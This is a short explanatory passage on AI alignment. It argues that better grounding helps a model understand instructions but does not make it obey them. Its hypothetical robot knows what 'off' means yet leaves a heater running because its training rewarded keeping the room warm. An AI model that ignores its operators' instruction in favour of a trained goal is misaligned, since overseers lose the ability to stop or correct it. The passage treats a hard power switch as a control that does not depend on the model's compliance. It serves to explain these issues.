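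Better grounding would make a model more likely to know what an instruction refers to, but it would not make the model follow the instruction. A robot could understand what "off" means and still leave the heater on because its training rewarded it for keeping the room warm. And a switch that cuts the robot's power works regardless of what the robot takes "off" to mean.
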